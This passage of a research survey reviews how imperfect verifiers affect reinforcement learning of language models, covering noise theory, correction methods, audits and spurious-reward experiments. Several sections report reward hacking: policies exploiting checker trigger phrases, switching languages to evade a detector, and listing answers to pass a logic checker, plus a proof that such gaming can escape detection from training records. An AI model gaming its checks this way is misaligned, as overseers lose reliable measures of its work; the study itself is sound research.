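Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the errors multiply the expected update by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. In the example the two standard deviations are equal, because the checker still accepts a quarter of the responses on average. But on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.34, and the expected update falls to 0.39 of its clean size instead of 0.6. These figures assume a large group. Because the ratio is positive, the division can change the size of the expected update but not its direction.

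### The prediction: a change of speed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. They follow b, the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every term except J is positive while b is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides what happens:

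- If J is above 0, b falls toward zero and the policy learns.
- If J is 0, the checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and b stays where it is.
- If J is below 0, wrong responses pass more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

In the first case, errors change how fast the policy learns, but it still solves every problem eventually. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. Their more detailed results show a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect checker, doubling the number of steps at that stage cuts the policy's remaining errors to a quarter, but with any false negatives, it only halves them.

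The prediction needs three assumptions. First, the chance of an error must depend only on whether the response is correct. If a certain phrase makes wrong responses pass, the policy can learn to write that phrase, and J no longer describes what happens. Second, J must be positive on the problem in question, not just on average across problems. On a problem with a wrong answer key, J is zero or negative even if the checker is accurate on other problems. Third, the policy must sometimes produce a correct response, because the formula gives no change at b = 1.

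The last assumption is that only the reward acts on the policy. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, b settles where the penalty's pull toward the starting point balances the push of the reward. When the reward signal is weaker, b settles closer to the starting point, and longer training can't move it further. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when the penalty is fixed.

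### Flipping verdicts on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7, and 13.4% at J = 0, hardly better than before training. At J = −0.1 it solved only 0.16%, a surprisingly steep drop for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write responses that exceeded the length limit, which score zero even if they are correct and so push J even lower.

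These results support the predicted directions. They don't show that the noisy runs would have caught up, since training stopped while they were still behind, and the team leaves that question open. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* examined whether noisy runs could catch up, using two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. It gave noisy runs more rollouts per problem, but a gap in accuracy remained even after a large increase. More rollouts make each update more reliable but don't add updates, so this doesn't quite test the theory.

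Rad and colleagues also compared two checkers with J = 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct responses and made no other errors, and its policy reached 16.0% accuracy. The other accepted 70% of wrong responses, and its policy reached 14.6%. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. When correct responses are rare, the first checker accepts almost nothing, so σ is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J / σ is 1.56 for the first checker and 0.68 for the second. The first checker's real advantage is smaller, because many of its groups of eight would contain no accepted response and provide no training signal.

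Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye report the most optimistic results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In their main experiment, an error reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the policy finished within one percentage point of the clean run, and at 30% it was two points behind. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best score fell by 8 points.

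At a 50% flip rate, where J is zero, the share of tests the policy passed still rose from 49% to 60%. The flips did not affect a penalty for omitting the code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each from 5% to 50%. The best scores ranged from 78% to 91%. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the policy scored 89.6%, against 87.8% with the rates exchanged. The team explains that the design can't show whether false positives do more harm. The program made two random decisions for each group: whether to fail all its tests and whether to pass all of them. If it chose exactly one, every rollout got the same reward and the policy learned nothing about correctness from that group. If it chose both, it reversed the results. Exchanging the two rates doesn't change the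 probabilities of these outcomes. All the combinations also used the same single random seed.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported similar tolerance in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv's team trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, it failed to learn, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

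El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the verdict on each rollout separately and trained mainly with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 65.7% with a perfect checker to 59.8% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and to 35.0% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives.

| Experiment | Model and test | What each error affected | J | Score without errors | Score with errors |
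|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | One rollout | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Whole group | 0.6 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | One rollout | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Whole question | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | One rollout | 0.7 | 52.2 | 39.5 |
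| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | One rollout | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | One rollout | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

The MBPP scores are the average share of tests passed at the best point of each run, and the other scores are the share of problems solved.

### Why the results differ

J alone clearly doesn't determine the loss. Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points at J = 0.2, while Qwen3-4B lost 13 at J = 0.7.

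The harm depends partly on whether an error affects a whole group or a single rollout. In the MBPP experiments, reversing 10% of groups lowered Qwen3 8B's peak score by about 1 point, while reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.6 and reversing 10% of individual test results by 4.6. GLM4 9B showed a similar pattern, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Reversing a group reverses every advantage in it, so when this happens to 10% of groups, the average update still points in the right direction, at 80% of its strength.

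Errors on single rollouts also create reward differences in groups that had none. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1 and all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong. Reversing the whole group gives 16 equal rewards and no update. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, at least one rollout passes with 81% probability, and GRPO then strongly reinforces a wrong response. Over many groups these mistaken updates point in different directions and tend to cancel, but a short run may not have time to average out the noise.

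The training setup also matters. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri et al. trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without clipping. When the number of epochs is fixed, slower learning leads to a lower score, and the KL penalty lowers the level at which learning stops. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points. Rad et al. and Plesner et al. both used clipping and no KL penalty.

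Tolerance of random error also depends on the model, but not in a consistent way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models under noisy rewards, among other conditions, and attributes their different results to what they learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on a trillion additional tokens of mathematics, and further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model behave more like Qwen. The difference in pretraining could explain why Llama-3.1-8B failed early in Lv and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at J = 0.3 when Qwen3-4B lost 27 in the same study with the same error rates. Qwen's apparent tolerance should also be interpreted cautiously, because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random.

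### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows p and q can rescale the verdicts so that they are right on average. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues use the formula

corrected reward = (verdict − p) / (1 − p − q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, an accepted response earns 1.5 and a rejected one earns −0.17. On average, a correct response then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

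Plain GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either omit the division or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. When they omit it, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.67 in the example. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so lowering the penalty might have much the same effect.

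For Llama-3.2-1B with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction raised the GSM8K score from 59.8% to 71.0%. Training with a perfect checker gave only 65.7%, so the correction must have done more than undo the errors. The team suggests that it also acts as regularization, helping the policy generalize. Alternatively, the KL penalty may have been holding back the clean run too. At the highest error rates, where J is 0.1, the correction recovered 3.6 of the 30.7 points lost.

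In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted two reward models' mistakes on the resulting set. One model rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted only 2% of the altered ones. With that model as the verifier, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score by 6.7 points. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers, so the true false-positive rate could be higher.

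Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. In one comparison, the team applied the rescaling to plain GRPO, where it should have no effect, and the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. If two mathematically equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, gains of 2 or 3 points from single runs are weak evidence.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only q, and that one rate can be enough to find the right direction for the update. If each accepted response gets a weight of q and each rejected one a weight of q − 1 (0.3 and −0.7 in the example), a correct response gets an average of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A wrong one gets an average of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. The update pushes down wrong responses and, on average, leaves correct ones alone, whatever the value of p.

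According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate q during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small model judge. When false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. When another team tested the method on wrong answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, it failed even with the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question.

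### Errors that cluster within a group

The theory assumes that errors on different rollouts are independent. In practice, the rollouts in a group answer the same question, often in the same notation, so a checker that misgrades one answer may well misgrade the others.

To measure this, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight math responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, where 0 would mean no clustering and 1 would mean that the responses in a group always share the same outcome. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent responses:

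8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

For judging the checker's errors, eight rollouts are therefore worth fewer than two independent ones.

Clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures in Xin's earlier audit of rewritten answers, so the most common errors are not the most clustered. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.66, but that model was also compressed to use less memory, which could have affected the result.

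These figures probably overstate how much the checkers' mistakes cluster. Xin calculated them from the checkers' verdicts and the stored answers, without human labels to show which verdicts were wrong. The figures also pool easy and hard problems. If a checker errs more often on hard problems, its errors will appear to cluster by problem even if they are independent. Xin does not separate this effect from the effect of shared notation.

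The choice among rule checkers mattered little for these responses. Xin recalculated the advantages with four checker configurations, and switching between any two reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The configurations mostly agreed because most of the policy's answers were clean and boxed.

Clustered errors did less harm than scattered ones on MBPP, but that experiment redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so a problem that gave a reversed signal in one pass would usually give a correct one in the next. An answer matcher that can't parse intervals will reject a correct interval answer on every pass, and further training won't average out that error.

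## What happens when the checker makes the same mistake every time?

A checker with fixed rules makes systematic errors, which recur whenever the problem or the response has the feature that triggers them. Xin's audit showed this with large answers that were off by one.

Suppose two checkers both accept every correct response and 10% of wrong ones. The first picks the 10% at random. Any wrong response then earns 0.1 on average, compared with 1 for a correct response, so over many updates the policy learns to avoid every kind of wrong response. The second checker accepts a wrong response only if it contains a certain phrase, which 10% of them do at first. A wrong response with the phrase always earns 1, as much as a correct one, so the policy can learn to use the phrase. J, the measure of how much signal survives, starts at 0.9 for both checkers. It stays there for the first but falls for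 the second as more wrong responses contain the phrase.

A systematic false negative pushes the policy away from whatever the checker rejects. The policy can still earn the reward if it can write the same answer in a form the checker accepts, but it cannot learn to solve a problem if no correct answer passes.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared different checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these perfectly, so the team could plant one error at a time in the checker and still track true accuracy. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with new problems at every step. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B solved 20.6% of the test problems and Olmo 3 7B solved 16.2%.

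| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy after training | Olmo 3 7B, accuracy after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
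| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Delay means the policy learns more slowly but ends near the accuracy of the error-free run. Olmo with random rejections fits this label only loosely, since it was still 13.5 points behind at the end. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls below that of the error-free run, and in a collapse it falls.

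The checker with the 10% tolerance accepted almost every rollout by about step 50. Nearly all groups then had identical rewards, which left the policy little to learn from, so training plateaued while many answers were still only approximately right.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy mostly solved the problem as usual after "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote a program it couldn't run and then made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

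Repeating the main runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

### What decides between delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by two properties of the trigger: how often it appears before training, and whether responses that contain it tend to be correct. They measure the second with a quantity called conditional advantage:

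conditional advantage of a trigger = average true advantage of the responses that contain it

The true advantage is what GRPO would calculate from a perfect checker's verdicts. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, it is +1.73 for each correct one and −0.58 for each wrong one. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong rollouts has one of −0.58.

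The team chose about 60 three-token phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase.

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
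| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally unhelpful, but one was twice as common as the other. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt repeatedly without answering. "Let me verify" disappeared. Correct responses without it also earned the reward, and they apparently became common faster than the phrase did. Both helpful phrases led to a plateau. They became more common along with correct answers, until the checker accepted most responses whether they were right or wrong.

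A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as well as it did with a perfect checker. To do harm, a trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" made wrong answers pass only half the time, the policies did not exploit it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a related condition mathematically. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In their simplified model of training, q grows when

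(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

Here g, h and n are directions of change in the model's weights that raise the probability of correct responses, wrongly accepted responses and rejected responses, respectively. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. It can also be negative and limit the growth of accepted errors.

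In a simulation that started with q at 10%, correctness improved throughout. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then declined, and when q started at 50%, correctness declined from the beginning.

The checker's initial error rate does not capture any of this. Egashira and colleagues removed half of a checker's symmetric tolerance range, so that it tolerated only overestimates or only underestimates. The modified checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially Olmo. The team suggests that the one-sided reward pushed the policies to overestimate or underestimate.

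J can be just as misleading. Collapse was possible even when the false-positive rate started very low, which puts J close to 1. In another experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-negative rate started near 100%, which puts J near 0, yet both policies found a way to earn the reward and then improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and Olmo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

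These errors were artificial, but similar collapses have happened with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a model judge accepted generic opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Verifiers that are ordinary programs can have such weaknesses too.

### A logic checker that models learned to get around

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and state which ones go east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and tests whether the predicted labels are right, instead of comparing the rule with a stored answer.

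A model can also pass this test without finding any rule, by listing the answers: "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". A stricter checker detects such lists by giving every train and car a new name and applying the response again. A real rule still works because the colors and other properties haven't changed, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

The team gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 16 model configurations and counted the responses that passed the first checker but failed the second.

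| Model | Responses that passed only the weaker checker, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5, three GPT-4 models and three Ministral models | 0 |

More than 90% of these responses came from the harder half of the puzzles. Some were obvious lists, while others were written as rules but named individual cars.

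Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. Their counts support a weaker claim, since two Olmo models trained with RLVR never did it, and the team had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models is more informative because version 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer. The count was 0 for the earlier version and 13 for version 3.1, which is still small.

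A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. With the weaker checker, the reward and the score under the stricter checker rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the stricter score stalled, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

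The late start of lists does not quite fit the results for trigger phrases. Lists must have been rare at first, and they never count as a correct answer, so they should have died out like "let me verify". But that phrase already appeared in 5.9% of responses, and the arithmetic policy could often earn the reward with correct answers. On a hard puzzle, a list may be the only accepted response in its group, which gives it the largest possible advantage. An exploit that starts out rare is therefore more likely to spread when the policy rarely finds correct answers.

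### Weak tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the gaps in an ordinary test suite have similar effects. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before collecting the results. One group of models trained on MBPP's Python problems with the original tests, which average 3.1 per problem. The other group trained with automatically generated tests, which replaced the originals and average 105.4 per problem.

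Everything else was the same for both groups. Zhang trained them with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps, repeated each run with five random seeds, and then graded all the models on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test suite. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with two models from other families.

The Qwen models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the extra tests. On the other problems, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The 90% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. Both groups improved on their starting model.

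About 9% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that failed and estimated that 47.6% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as time limits or faults in the extra tests. For example, one problem asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, and the extra tests expected 0 for "Aaa" when the answer is 1. The estimate fell from 68.8% as Zhang found more such faults.

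| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the wrongly rewarded programs that were really wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Correlation between a problem's weakness before training and its false positives during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Change in the share of false positives during training | Flat | Slight fall | Flat |

The middle row comes from an audit done before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the original model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well where the false positives would appear.

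These errors recurred, since a wrong program that passed once would pass again. But the policies don't seem to have learned to exploit them. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and the share of false positives didn't grow during training. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that were actually wrong were all different. The original tests also rewarded correct programs, so the reward gave the policy no incentive to favor wrong ones.

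However, in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests. In those groups, only programs that failed the larger suite received positive advantage.

The experiment cannot show what weak tests do with larger models, longer tasks or much longer training. A more capable policy can find more gaps in the tests, as the attacks on SWE-bench Verified demonstrated. Zhang trained two of the model families for 800 steps and again saw no growth in false positives, but a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The Qwen models also improved by less than 3 points with either set of tests, so there was little progress for weak tests to undo. Zhang notes that the design could not reliably detect a true difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points.

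### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

Wrong answer keys caused much larger losses. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a collection in which every key was supposed to be a wrong answer given by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier work had found that the model learned almost as well from these keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang first removed the 16.4% of problems whose keys were actually right, which left 12,769. They identified these by having GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then having a checker and a second model compare those answers with the keys.

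The team then trained the same model with GRPO on the cleaned collection. Compared with training on correct keys, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss across the tests grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

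The training reward, by contrast, was about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with correct ones, because the model already tended to make the mistakes that the keys contained. GRPO reinforced those mistakes, and the policy explored fewer alternatives.

Keys chosen at random did even more harm and left the model less accurate than before training. The policy could match such a key only by luck, so GRPO reinforced whatever preceded the lucky guess.

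Human errors in the training data also lowered models' scores. Zhu and Kang hand-checked the reference queries for 600 training problems from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of the problems. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected problems than after training on the originals.

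### Why the outcomes differ

Gupta and Joshi attribute the differences between such results to whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Training tends to stall or collapse when it can; otherwise, performance losses are small or build up gradually. This distinction explains the arithmetic and logic experiments well. However, they class wrong answer keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit, which is hard to reconcile with the high rewards in Zhu and Kang's runs.

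The studies are easier to reconcile if we consider separately whether one trick fools the checker on many problems and whether correct responses still earn the reward.

| Study | Wrong response that earned the reward | Works on other problems? | Do correct responses earn it too? | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Any response containing "python" | Yes | Yes | Collapse |
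| Helff and colleagues | A list of labels | Yes | Yes | Stalled |
| Zhang | A program with a bug that the tests missed | Mostly no | Yes | No measurable loss |
| Zhu and Kang | A mistake the model already tended to make | Mostly no | No | Loss of 8.5 to 10 points |

A trick that fools the checker on every problem is reinforced on every problem. A bug that the tests for one problem miss usually earns no reward on others, and if correct programs also pass those tests, the policy can keep improving despite the bug. A wrong answer key also affects only one problem, but it denies reward to the correct answer, so the harm grows with the number of wrong keys.

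This explanation is tentative because no experiment varied the two properties separately, and the studies used different models and tasks. It suggests that a test suite would do more harm if its tests for every problem had the same gap, for instance if the harness counted every program that exits early as a success.

### What the training record cannot reveal

In several of these experiments, the reward rose while true performance stalled or fell. The researchers could see this only because they had a better checker for comparison. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot in general detect the problem from the training record alone, even when it includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's weights.

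The argument compares a situation in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both, so the policy receives the same rewards and the training records have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only the training records must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to fix the problem. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B, and only one kind is correct. Making B less likely helps if A is correct but hurts if B is correct. The verifier's record is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only that record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses.

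The proofs assume that the monitor has no other information about correctness, but developers usually have some. Anyone who understands the train puzzles can see that a list of names isn't a rule, and can test for such lists by renaming the trains. The result implies that collecting more verdicts can't supply this extra information, so it has to come from outside the verifier.

In an audit, a person or a better checker determines whether a response that the original checker accepted is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training update. The adjustment makes responses like the audited errors less likely, but leaves out any change that would slow the growth of the overall acceptance rate. Training therefore shifts probability from accepted errors to correct responses.

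They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that made cheating easy. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits in this test never made mistakes, but real audits would.

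Occasional use of a perfect checker also helped in the arithmetic experiments. Using it every 10 steps was enough to make a plateau temporary. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Audits can also focus on the weakest tests. In Zhang's Qwen runs, 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of the false positives.

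*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no audits. It relies on the fact that failing a test often proves a program wrong, even though passing doesn't prove it right. On three sets of programming problems, 20% to 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, while every program that failed them was wrong.

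The method, called NOPO, therefore makes rejected responses less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. Making wrong answers less likely doesn't show the policy what to do instead, so NOPO multiplies the update for each group by the share of its rollouts that passed. The weight is 0.25 if 4 of 16 passed, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which none passed. NOPO also penalizes a rejected response less strongly once it has become less likely than it was under the original model.

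Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on programming, logic and mathematics, using pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Qwen3 4B averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. With one attempt, GRPO usually did better on the two programming sets for which the team reports results.

| Qwen3 4B | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
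|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

NOPO keeps a wider range of solutions, but it raises the chance that the policy's first answer is correct only slightly or not at all. GRPO would be better here for a user who wants a single answer, despite its false positives.

NOPO also needs a verifier that catches many errors. When a model judge flagged only about a tenth of the wrong responses on a set of Olympiad problems, NOPO had no consistent advantage over GRPO. The verifier's rejections must be reliable too. Math answer matchers and overly specific software tests both reject some correct responses, and NOPO would train the policy to avoid those responses if it used either as the verifier.

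## Do the gains come from the checker's verdicts at all?

Some models improve even when their rewards carry no information about which answers are right. The checker's verdicts cannot cause that improvement, so they may not account for all of an ordinary RLVR gain either.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR math problems, varying only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

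| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss accepts half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones, so J is 0 and the theory of random errors predicts no learning. This holds even if the model is already right most of the time, because GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, and if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are too. But rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none changed nothing.

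The effect depended heavily on the model. Coin-toss rewards left OLMo2 and Llama 3 models about where they started or made them worse, although correct rewards helped the OLMo2 models. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from coin-toss rewards and 15.3 from correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

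The starting score of 49.4% may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, whose critique includes Shao and colleagues' paper, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a model can do with ordinary prompting. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives 64.3% as an alternative starting score. From there, the gain would be 6.5 points with coin-toss rewards and 14.2 with correct rewards. This is a rough comparison because it combines scores from different prompts. But Shao and colleagues found the model very sensitive to prompts, and even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its initial score substantially. As with models that learn to box their answers, some of the improvement may come from overcoming a bad prompt.

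### Does clipping amplify old habits?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. In a typical setup, a reward has no effect once a token's probability is more than 20% above its value at sampling, and a penalty has no effect once it is more than 20% below. Suppose the rewards are random and a token's probability starts at 0.5. If it rises above 0.6, only penalties still affect it, and they push it back down. If it falls below 0.4, only rewards still affect it, and they push it back up.

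A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, and no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore only raise its probability. Over many updates, the policy becomes more likely to produce tokens that were already likely.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. During training with coin-toss rewards, the share containing code rose to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

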